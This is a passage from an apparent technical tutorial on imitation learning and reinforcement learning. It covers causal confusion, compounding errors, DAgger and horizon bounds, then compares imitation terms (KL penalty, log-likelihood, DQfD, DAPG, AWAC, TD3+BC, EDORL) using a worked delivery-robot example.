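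The link between test loss and performance also weakens when the states come from a policy other than the expert's. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, trained clones on simulated running and hopping robots. When the expert had visited the states, a lower test loss clearly meant better performance. When weaker policies had visited them and a near-expert policy had supplied the action labels, the loss predicted performance much less well. A random 5% of the data gave about 90% of the full datasets' performance, whereas image classifiers needed about 20%. Much of the remaining data lowered the loss in states that a good policy seldom visits.

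A clone can also predict the expert well for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a clone can learn to brake when the light is on. It does well on held-out recordings, where the expert's braking switches on the light. When the clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone fails to brake for a pedestrian.

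This mistake is called causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues induced it in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the clone's input. All the policies had almost no error on held-out data, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. They also reproduce figures from an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game, in which clones given the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than clones without it, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. When driving, the clones given the path covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

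The previous action is a particularly common cause of this problem, because experts tend to repeat what they just did. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and presents a remedy that needs only the recordings. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by asking the expert about states where candidate policies disagree, or by running the policies and comparing their returns. If the engineer can choose where each run starts, the method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) needs neither further questions to the expert nor a reward function. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the starting state to work out which inputs to hide. They tested this on two small control problems.

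### Compounding errors

Even a clone that uses the right inputs makes occasional mistakes, and a mistake can take it to a state where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as follows. If the clone disagrees with the expert with average probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over $T$ steps

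$$J_c(\hat\pi)\le J_c(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound has one factor of $T$ because the clone has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and a second because, in the worst case, every step after that mistake incurs the full cost. The bound holds for any cost of this size, so it covers collisions as well as lost reward.

For example, suppose a cloned driver leaves the road with probability 0.001 at each step and never returns. Over 100 steps it spends about 4.9 steps off the road on average. Over 200 steps it spends about 18.8, nearly four times as many. If it could return to the road after one step, doubling the length of the drive would only double the average time off the road, from 0.1 steps to 0.2.

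Early mistakes do the most harm because they leave the most time for things to go wrong. Lei and colleagues use this to choose training data. Their method keeps more examples from the first steps of each episode and favours rare states and actions with a high estimated value. It beat random selection for the same amount of data.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the clone's mistakes

One remedy is to show the learner what the expert would do after a mistake. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), does this in rounds. It first trains a clone on the expert's demonstrations. The clone then runs in the environment, and the expert labels each state the clone reaches with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled states to the dataset, trains a new clone on the full dataset, and repeats. At the end, the engineer keeps the clone that does best in validation.

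A clone from an early round may reach states that a competent policy never would. The algorithm can therefore let the expert choose a share of the actions at first and reduce that share over the rounds.

The guarantee depends on how easily the expert can recover. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average error, on all the states collected over $N$ rounds, of the single policy that fits them best. With enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy that satisfies

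$$J_c(\hat\pi)\le J_c(\pi_E)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with the horizon. If the expert can get back on the road within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the damage grows linearly with the horizon. If the road runs along a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the quadratic growth returns.

This method requires repeated access to the expert. Labels are easy to get when the expert is a trained policy. They are harder to get from a person, who in a driving task has to judge the right steering angle for a car they are not driving. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations a half-trained clone would reach. The half-trained clone also has to act in the environment to collect data, so it can cause real accidents on hazardous tasks.

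### When the horizon matters less

For years, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that plain cloning with the log loss can do much better than the bound suggests. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to the set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner can represent. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

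$$J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. The horizon does not appear on its own. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals $H$ and the loss grows linearly. If the total reward is at most 1 however long the task lasts, as when the only reward is for success at the end, the bound does not depend on the horizon at all. With a million candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, for instance, 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. Real networks can represent far more than a million policies, so the formula is more useful for showing how the loss scales than for deciding how many demonstrations to record.

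The proof uses the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode, rather than at a single step. The clone loses no reward in an episode without a disagreement, and at most $R$ in an episode with one, however early it occurs. The two policies pass through the same states until they first disagree, so this probability is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control. Good performance on the expert's trajectories therefore carries over to the clone's own runs, with no extra factor for the horizon.

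This is consistent with the older bound, which holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. A driver with a 0.001 chance of error per step is more likely to make at least one mistake on a longer drive. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed, and longer demonstrations also contain more steps to learn from.

The result requires the clone to use one policy, or at least shared parameters, for all time steps. If it learns a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with the horizon and brings back a factor of $H$. DAgger can still help in that case, but most neural-network policies share their parameters. The expert must also lie within the set of policies the learner can represent. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert at some fixed rate per step, the quadratic growth can return. This second condition can easily fail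 when the expert sees more than the clone or its strategy is too complicated for the clone's network.

The choice of loss matters when training stops short of the optimum, as it always does with neural networks. If the loss counts wrong actions, the effect of a small remaining error per step on performance can grow with the horizon, whereas with the log loss, the effect of a given gap from the optimal training loss does not depend on the horizon.

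Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for walking, and on the Atari game BeamRider. Each expert was an RL agent made deterministic. The clone had the same network architecture but started from random weights, so it could represent the expert. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so the expert's average was 1. On Walker2d, the gap between clone and expert stayed about the same at every horizon. On BeamRider, it shrank slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because each demonstration contained more data.

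The gap did grow in a task where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer sequences require a more complicated expert, so $\log|\Pi|$ must grow with the horizon even though the network shares its parameters.

### Experts that act at random

Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert randomises, the loss generally shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, instead of $1/n$. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed accuracy can grow with the square of the horizon, even when the clone uses one policy throughout. No interactive method can avoid this quadratic growth without further assumptions. The growth is linear again if no single action changes the expected return by more than a constant.

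This makes safety-constrained experts harder to clone, because they often have to randomise to make full use of their cost limit. Suppose the delivery robot's engineer clones the reward-maximising expert from twenty trips, all of them short cuts. The smoothed clone takes a different action from the expert with probability 2/23, or about 0.09. If the engineer instead clones the safety-constrained expert with the limit of 0.1, the typical error in the probability of the short cut is also about 0.09. With 200 trips, the error falls to 0.01 for the reward-maximising expert but only to 0.03 for the safety-constrained one.

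*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that when the expert's feedback is noisy, the optimal approach is on-policy distillation, in which the expert labels trajectories the learner has generated.

### Continuous actions can make errors grow exponentially

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the clone to match the expert's actions exactly most of the time. That is possible when the choice is between a short cut and a detour, but a clone that predicts a steering angle will almost always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which the average distance between the clone's action and the expert's shrinks like $1/n$ while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. In such tasks, the clone's performance depends on whether small errors die out or grow.

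They prove that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look harmless. In their main result, the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control, so the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast. The learner doesn't know the system's dynamics and cannot practise. If it returns a smooth policy that depends only on the current state, with no randomness or with noise that is the same in every state, then some systems of this kind make its error at run time at least proportional to

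$$1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n$$

until the error reaches a fixed ceiling. Here $\epsilon_n$ is the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own states with $n$ demonstrations. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The result doesn't depend on how the learner uses the demonstrations, so it also covers offline RL methods that know the cost function.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two directions of motion, only one of which appears in the demonstrations. In one version of the example, a clone that copies the expert in the demonstrated direction has one free parameter, the strength $a$ of its correction in the other direction. A small deviation in the undemonstrated direction is multiplied at each step by $1.5+a$ in system A and by $-0.875+a$ in system B.

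The expert in system A uses $a=-1.5$, which removes the deviation at once. In system B, the same correction multiplies the deviation by −2.375. The best compromise, $a\approx-0.31$, still makes the deviation grow by about 19% per step in both systems, or about 31-fold in 20 steps. Both systems would settle if the clone did nothing, but doing nothing doesn't match the demonstrations. Copying the demonstrated part of the expert's behaviour cancels the interaction between the two directions that keeps system A stable.

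Simchowitz and colleagues trained clones on a system built this way. As training went on, the held-out loss fell while the run-time error rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy tested, because the errors from random actions did not accumulate.

If the system is unstable without the expert's control, the error can grow like $2^H$. No method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can prevent this in every such system, whatever kind of policy it uses.

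These are worst-case results about specially constructed systems. In the Walker2d experiment, which also had continuous actions, the gap to the expert did not grow with the horizon. But the worst-case results do show that a policy that succeeds on the expert's states can still fail at run time, even when the system is stable and the expert is simple. They don't apply to an agent that goes on to practise in the environment, which is one more reason to follow cloning with online learning.

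### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Action chunking is a fairly simple remedy for stable systems. The policy observes the state, chooses a short sequence of actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent the exponential growth if the system is stable on its own. The policy can't amplify its own errors during a chunk because it doesn't react to them, and the system's stability shrinks the deviation before the next decision. In the experiments by Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and adding chunks improved them further.

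Many robot arms meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller already steers the arm to whatever position the policy outputs. However, the policy can't respond to anything new during a chunk, such as a person stepping in front of the robot, so chunks need to be short near hazards or a separate system has to be able to interrupt them.

When the system is unstable without control, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions in some of the recordings, while labelling each state with the action the expert intended. The noise pushes the system slightly off course, and the labels show how the expert brings it back. They prove that this is enough to avoid exponential growth in error if the system is stable under the expert's control, without querying the expert repeatedly as DAgger does. On HalfCheetah, the simulated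 running robot, sufficiently large noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that return to the expert several times. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early clones sometimes performed too badly to collect useful data.

If the expert is itself a trained policy, the engineer can add the noise earlier, while training the expert. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, trained experts on the full state of a simulated walking robot, then cloned them into policies that received only recent camera images. Experts trained with extra motor noise sometimes produced better clones than experts trained without it.

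On a task with hazards, adding noise to the expert's actions during recording can cause accidents the expert is meant to avoid. A safety-constrained expert that operates at its limit will exceed that limit if the noise sometimes pushes it into a hazard. The engineer can record the noisy runs in a simulator, reduce the noise near hazards, or give the expert a stricter limit to allow for the noise.

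## Adding the imitation term to the reward objective

An agent that starts from the clone and then maximises reward alone can drift away from the expert as soon as online training begins. To hold it near the expert, engineers add an imitation term to the objective, usually a log-likelihood term or a KL penalty. A log-likelihood term rewards the agent for giving high probability to the expert's recorded actions:

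$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)+w\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

A KL penalty charges the agent for differing from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the clone, in the states the agent itself visits:

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The coefficients $w$ and $\alpha$ are the regularisation strengths. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) subtract the penalty from the reward, so the agent maximises the discounted sum of $r-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ over all steps. If the reference policy chooses actions uniformly at random, the penalty becomes a bonus for acting unpredictably. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used RL algorithm, uses this bonus to encourage exploration.

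### What the demonstrations can supply

Both forms measure a KL divergence, but in opposite directions. With the expert first, the divergence in a given state splits into two averages over the expert's actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi_E(a\mid s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

KL(expert to agent) is the average log-probability that the expert assigns to its own actions, minus the average log-probability that the agent assigns to those same actions. The agent does not affect the first average, and the demonstrations, which are a sample of the expert's actions, give an estimate of the second. Raising the log-likelihood of the demonstrations therefore lowers KL(expert to agent), and the engineer needs only the demonstrations to compute that log-likelihood.

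The expert's average matters only if the engineer sets a target for how closely the agent must match the expert. Even a perfect clone of the delivery robot's expert has an expected log loss of 0.637 per trip, so an algorithm that kept raising $w$ until the agent's expected loss fell below that would never stop.

Computing KL(agent ‖ expert) requires the expert's probability for an action the agent chose, perhaps in a state that no demonstration contains. Papadopoulos and Vouros give this as their reason for using the log-likelihood in SCOPIL. A KL penalty needs a substitute for the expert, unless the expert is a trained policy whose action probabilities are available.

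The behaviour clone usually stands in for the demonstrator's policy. Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards Using Guidance from Offline Demonstration*, use a GAIL-style classifier instead. Their algorithm, LOGO, first takes an ordinary RL step, then moves the policy towards the demonstrator's by reducing KL(agent to demonstrator). The limit on the size of this second step shrinks during training. The classifier's output estimates the log-ratio of the two policies, but it also depends on how often each policy reaches a state, so the agent receives an extra penalty for visiting states the demonstrator never visited.

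The classifier can work with demonstrations that leave out part of what the agent sees. Rengarajan and colleagues trained a wheeled robot with a laser scanner to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Their demonstrator came from a simpler simulator with no obstacle, and it nearly always hit the obstacle when they tested it. The classifier compared only the readings that both policies had, such as the robot's position relative to the target. The agent learned how to approach the target from this comparison and learned to avoid the obstacle from its own trials.

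The log-likelihood term and the KL penalty also differ in the states they cover. If the agent drifts off the road and the expert never did, the log-likelihood term gives it no direct guidance there. A KL penalty still applies, but the clone was not trained on such states, and it can destabilise training if it assigns high probability to the wrong actions.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single decision, the KL-regularised problem has an exact solution. The agent chooses probabilities $\pi(a)$ that sum to 1 and maximise

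$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ must equal the same constant $\mu$:

$$r(a)-\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}-\alpha=\mu$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ and choosing $\mu$ so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b\pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\alpha}}$$

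The agent multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. In a task with many steps, the critic's value replaces $r(a)$ and includes expected future penalties. The algorithm in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* solves this problem in each state at every planning step.

For the delivery robot, take the smoothed clone from the previous section as the reference and set $\alpha=2$.

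| Action | Reward | Clone's probability | Multiplied by $e^{r/2}$ | Agent's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 10 | 0.348 | 51.6 | 0.608 |
| Detour | 8 | 0.609 | 33.2 | 0.391 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.043 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The expected reward rises from 8.35 to 9.21, but the expected cost rises from 0.104 to 0.182, nearly twice the limit of 0.1. The agent is still close to the clone by the divergence in its objective, which is only 0.16. A perfect clone would hardly help, because the agent would still take the short cut 58% of the time, with an expected cost of 0.173.

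Staying close to a safe expert does not preserve the expert's safety, because the formula has no term for safety. The short cut's reward is 2 higher than the detour's, so the agent multiplies the expert's odds of taking it by $e^{2/2}\approx2.7$. This factor would be the same even if every short cut ended in a collision.

The penalty does protect reward. The expert's policy is one of those the agent could have chosen, so the best regularised policy must score at least as well on the regularised objective. The agent's own divergence cannot be negative, which leaves

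$$J_r(\pi^*)\ge J_r(\pi_E)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The divergence from the robot's expert to its clone is about 0.046, so the bound guarantees a reward of at least $8.667-0.093\approx8.57$. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves the same kind of bound for longer tasks, with extra terms for an imperfect expert and imperfect optimisation. The argument relies on the agent maximising reward, so it gives no matching guarantee for cost.

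### The same decision with a log-likelihood term

Now suppose the engineer uses a log-likelihood term with $w=2$ on the twenty raw recordings, 7 short cuts and 13 detours. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the short cut and the detour, the agent maximises

$$10p+8q+2\,(0.35\ln p+0.65\ln q)$$

Setting the derivatives equal to a constant $\mu$, as before, gives $p=0.7/(\mu-10)$ and $q=1.3/(\mu-8)$. These sum to 1 when $\mu\approx11.18$. The agent takes the short cut with probability 0.59 and the detour with probability 0.41, for an expected cost of 0.177. It never waits, because waiting earns no reward and doesn't appear in the recordings.

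The two forms give almost the same policy until a new road opens that would earn 12 and appears in no recording. With the likelihood term, moving probability to the new road always gains 12 per unit, so $\mu$ rises to 12. The short cut then gets $0.7/2=0.35$, the detour gets $1.3/4=0.325$, and the new road gets the remaining 0.325. With a KL penalty towards an unsmoothed clone, the policy can never take the new road, because the clone gives it probability zero.

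| Imitation term | Short cut | Detour | New road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, $w=2$ | 0.350 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| KL penalty to unsmoothed clone, $\alpha=2$ | 0.594 | 0.406 | 0 |
| KL penalty to smoothed clone, $\alpha=2$ | 0.504 | 0.324 | 0.171 |

In the last row, the agent takes the new road 17% of the time only because smoothing adds an imaginary trip along it.

The log-likelihood term penalises an unrecorded action only because giving it probability leaves less for the recorded ones. If the new road gave a reward of 100, the agent would take it on 98% of trips. The owner would want this if the road opened after the recordings were made, but it would be dangerous if the expert avoided the road because it crosses a railway line. The imitation term does not distinguish between these two cases.

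The two forms also differ on actions that the expert rarely took. The log-likelihood falls to minus infinity as the probability of any recorded action approaches zero, so the agent must keep some probability on every action that appears even once, including the expert's mistakes. A KL penalty lets the agent drop such an action for only a small penalty.

### DQfD: ranking the expert's action first

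Hester and colleagues built Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) on an algorithm with no separate policy. A network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, except about once in a hundred steps, when it picks one at random.

The demonstrations include rewards, so the Bellman equation alone could in principle train the network. But Q-learning updates each value using the highest value in the next state. The expert tried only a few of the possible actions, and the network's values for the rest are close to arbitrary. The update picks out the largest of these errors and spreads it to earlier states.

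DQfD prevents this with a margin loss on each demonstrated step, where $a_E$ is the expert's action:

$$J_E(Q)=\max_a\big[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\big]-Q(s,a_E)$$

The margin $\ell$ is 0 for the expert's action and 0.8 for every other action. If the expert took the detour and the network assigns a value of 9 to the short cut and 8 to the detour, the loss is $9.8-8=1.8$. The loss is zero only when the value of the expert's action is at least 0.8 higher than that of every other action.

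Training starts with 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone. Each update combines the margin loss with a one-step Q-learning loss, a ten-step Q-learning loss and a small penalty on large network weights. The agent then begins to play, storing its own experience alongside the demonstrations, which it never deletes, and learning from both. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrated steps.

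With DQfD, Hester and colleagues achieved the best published scores for deep RL at the time on 11 of their 42 Atari games. When they removed the margin loss on two of these, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, the agent started with much lower scores and improved more slowly. A related method that replaces the margin loss with a log-likelihood loss did worse than DQfD on both games, but much better than two methods that only add the demonstrations to the agent's stored experience.

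The margin loss takes a maximum over actions, so in a large action space it corrects only one margin violation at a time. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version that penalises every action within the margin. This version had considerably outperformed DQfD on many block-building tasks with sparse rewards.

A margin loss suits an expert with one correct action per state. The delivery robot's expert takes the detour two times in three, and the average margin loss is lowest when the detour leads by 0.8, so an agent trained on that loss alone would take the detour every time. It would exceed the looser cost limit of 0.2, as would a clone that always takes its most probable action.

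### DAPG: a demonstration gradient that fades

Demonstration-augmented policy gradient (DAPG) is the method behind the robot-hand results in the first section. After the cloning stage, Rajeswaran and colleagues adjust the policy directly. The adjustment uses the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$, which is the value of an action minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state. An ordinary policy gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. DAPG adds a second sum over the demonstrations $D$:

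$$g=\sum_{(s,a)\in\rho_\pi}\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)+\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,w_k$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ is the agent's latest batch of experience and $k$ counts the updates. The second sum is the gradient of the log-likelihood term, with weight

$$w_k=0.1\times0.95^{k}\times\max_{(s,a)\in\rho_\pi}A^\pi(s,a)$$

At first, each demonstrated action is weighted by a tenth of the highest advantage in the agent's latest batch. The coefficient on that advantage halves about every 13 or 14 updates. After the 52 updates that the hand needed to learn to move a ball, the coefficient had fallen to about 7% of its starting value.

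Ideally, DAPG would weight each demonstrated action by its advantage, but estimating the advantages would take extra trials. It therefore gives the expert's best and worst actions the same weight.

Demonstrations can still help after cloning because, as Rajeswaran and colleagues explain, different parts of a demonstration are useful at different stages of learning. For example, RL had to make the hand's grip on the hammer reliable before the agent could use what the demonstrations showed about hitting the nail.

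DAPG clearly outperformed DDPGfD, an earlier method that mixes demonstrations into the agent's stored experience, on all four hand tasks. Its policies were also more robust to changes in the ball's mass and size than policies trained from scratch with a shaped reward. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later used DAPG to speed up learning on real robot hardware. But Rengarajan and colleagues found that LOGO beat DAPG on three of four simulated tasks with sparse rewards and demonstrations from a weaker, partly trained policy.

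### AWAC: copying good actions more strongly

Advantage-weighted actor-critic, from *AWAC* (2020), removes the assumption that every recorded action deserves equal weight. It trains a critic on the recorded data and then clones the data with a weight on each step:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim B}\big[e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $B$ is the replay buffer, which holds the original data and, later, the agent's own experience. The weights come from the closed-form optimum above. If the reference is the mixture of policies that produced the buffer, the best regularised policy is proportional to the reference probability times $e^{A/\alpha}$. AWAC fits the network to that target by maximum likelihood. The buffer already contains each action in proportion to its reference probability, so AWAC only has to multiply by the exponential factor, without a separate clone to supply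 $\pi_0(a\mid s)$.

For the delivery robot with $\alpha=2$, each recorded short cut gets $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of a detour. With seven short cuts and thirteen detours in the data, the resulting policy takes the short cut 59% of the time. The new road gets no weight until the agent happens to try it.

During online learning, the agent's own trips join the old recordings in the buffer, so the agent stays close to a mix of the two. *AWAC* reports that methods with an explicit model of the recorded behaviour are far more conservative and make less use of new data. Doing without such a model helps the agent learn from new trips, but it also weakens the tie to the expert. If the buffer held only the agent's latest trips, each further round would multiply the odds of a short cut by 2.7, raising the share of short cuts from 59% to 80% and then 92%. In practice the old recordings stay in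 the buffer and slow this drift, but the agent's growing experience dilutes them.

### TD3+BC: a squared-error term

For continuous actions there is an even simpler option. Fujimoto and Gu, in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), started from TD3, an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy $\pi(s)$. They added one cloning term to its policy update, so the agent maximises

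$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[c\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

where $c$ weighs the critic against imitation. They designed it for offline RL, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset with rewards and cannot practise. An offline agent is prone to overrate actions that are missing from the data. As *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) explains, these errors compound during training and can make learning collapse. TD3 reduces them by training two critics and using the lower estimate, and the squared-error term keeps the agent near actions for which the critic has evidence.

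TD3+BC also divides the critic's values by their average size in each batch, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes. Without this step, multiplying every reward by ten would make the imitation term ten times weaker relative to the value term. With it, Fujimoto and Gu's algorithm matched the best offline RL algorithms of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a strong baseline.

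Minimising the squared error is equivalent to maximising the log-likelihood of the recorded actions under a Gaussian policy with fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. The TD3+BC term is the case $\sigma^2=1/2$. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same fixed $\sigma$ is also the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. It is the same in both directions, so the only remaining choice is which states to measure it in. TD3+BC uses the recorded states.

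With a squared-error penalty, the agent can take any action, but the penalty grows with distance from the recorded one. If the critic's value rises by $g$ for each unit of steering angle, the agent chooses an angle $cg/2$ units away from the expert's. This deviation is sensible on an open road, where a slightly different angle has slightly different results, but dangerous beside a cliff if the critic has not yet learned where the edge is.

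The squared error also pulls the agent towards the average of the demonstrated actions. If the driver sometimes passes a post on the left and sometimes on the right, the average route runs into the post. The agent avoids it only if the critic's value estimates favour one side strongly enough to outweigh this pull.

### Imitating throughout training, or only at the start

Manna, Naha and Adib Yaghmaie (2025), in *Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems*, avoid this averaging with a more flexible clone. Like a diffusion policy, it turns random noise into an action in several steps, so it can pass the post on either side. They feed the same noise $\eta$ to the agent and the clone $\pi_b$ in the expert's recorded states, and minimise

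$$J(\pi)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,\eta}\,\big\|\pi(s,\eta)-\pi_b(s,\eta)\big\|^2$$

$J$ is the system's average running cost, which serves as negative reward and is unrelated to any safety limit. The method, EDORL, compares the agent with a clone, as a KL penalty does, but only in states where the clone has data. The agent starts untrained. Its critic learns only from online experience, while the imitation term guides the policy from the first update.

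On three pendulum-balancing tasks, EDORL reached the expert's level in roughly half as many gradient steps as the same algorithm without demonstrations. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it took about 200,000 steps instead of 700,000. These counts don't include training the expert and the clone. The advantage was smaller when the expert was poorer, because the imitation term then pulled the agent towards worse behaviour.

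Manna and colleagues also analyse systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They prove that, if the imitation term is strong enough and some further conditions hold, exact gradient descent converges at a steady rate and every policy along the way keeps the system stable. The stability comes mainly from the running cost, which goes to infinity as a controller approaches instability, so small enough steps cannot cross that boundary. The convergence rate comes from the imitation term and requires the recorded states to vary in every direction. This condition would fail in the earlier example of a system with an undemonstrated direction of motion. The proof also assumes exact gradients, which a learner with a neural-network critic does not have.

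An engineer can also drop the imitation term once online training starts. Nilsen, Quick and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, using a simulated farm of four turbines. A turbine slows the wind for those behind it, so turning the front turbines slightly away from the wind can raise the total output. Their expert was an optimiser that calculated the best angles for steady wind from perfect knowledge of the incoming wind. They cloned its actions by maximum likelihood and trained the critic to predict its returns, then continued with ordinary SAC.

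Pretraining on expert demonstrations avoided most of the early power loss but made little difference to the final result. Without pretraining, the agent initially produced about 12% less power than turbines that simply face the wind, while pretrained agents started close to that baseline. After 250,000 steps, all versions were around 4% above the baseline, whether they had started from 0, 10, 50 or 200 expert episodes. After 500,000 steps, they were just over 6% above it, slightly more than the 5.96% gain from a controller that looks up precomputed angles.

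At 250,000 steps, the agents with 10 expert episodes were ahead of those with larger datasets, with 4.64% against 3.78%. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that more data may have made the agent stick too closely to the steady-wind strategy, but with five training runs per version they cannot rule out chance.

The wind-farm agent probably didn't need an imitation term because its reward, the power gain over the baseline, came at every step, so it could learn from small improvements. Rengarajan and colleagues tried the same approach on sparse-reward tasks, cloning the demonstrator and then continuing with plain RL. Cloning gave the agent a better start, but it then failed to improve. Another reason to keep some restriction is to preserve an expert's safety limit, which a reward for power or speed does not include.

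### Matching the form to the data

The choice of imitation term depends mainly on whether the data include rewards, how varied the expert's actions are, and what the agent should do with actions that aren't in the data. If the agent has to respect a cost limit, it needs a separate constraint whichever term is used.

| Data and task | Suitable form | Treatment of unrecorded actions |
|---|---|---|
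| A few good demonstrations without rewards | Log-likelihood term (DAPG, SCOPIL) | No direct penalty |
| Enough demonstrations for a good clone, or an expert policy that reports its probabilities | KL penalty | Heavy penalty, infinite where the reference gives zero |
| Demonstrations that lack some of the agent's sensor readings | KL penalty estimated by a classifier (LOGO) | Penalty depends on the classifier |
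| Demonstrations with rewards, discrete actions, one right answer per state | Margin loss (DQfD) | Ranks them below the expert's action |
| Data of mixed quality with rewards | Advantage-weighted likelihood (AWAC) | No weight until the agent tries them |
| Data with rewards, continuous actions, one typical action per state | Squared error (TD3+BC) | Penalty grows with distance |
| Continuous actions, several good ways to do the task | Squared distance to a flexible clone (EDORL) | Penalty grows with distance from the clone's action |
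| Informative reward at every step, no safety limit to preserve | Cloning first, then plain RL | No penalty |

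## Setting the strength of the imitation term and when to reduce it

If the coefficient on the imitation term is too small, the agent loses the expert's skill before it has learned enough from reward to replace it. If the coefficient is too large, the agent keeps the expert's mistakes and can do little better than the expert. The best value also changes during training, because the critic's estimates are poor at first and usually improve.

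The table shows the effect on the delivery robot, which has a KL penalty towards the smoothed clone of its safety-constrained expert. The demonstration loss is the agent's expected log loss per trip on the expert's actions.

| Strength α | Short-cut probability | Expected reward | Expected cost | Divergence from clone | Demonstration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone only | 0.35 | 8.35 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.68 |
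| 10 | 0.40 | 8.66 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 9.21 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
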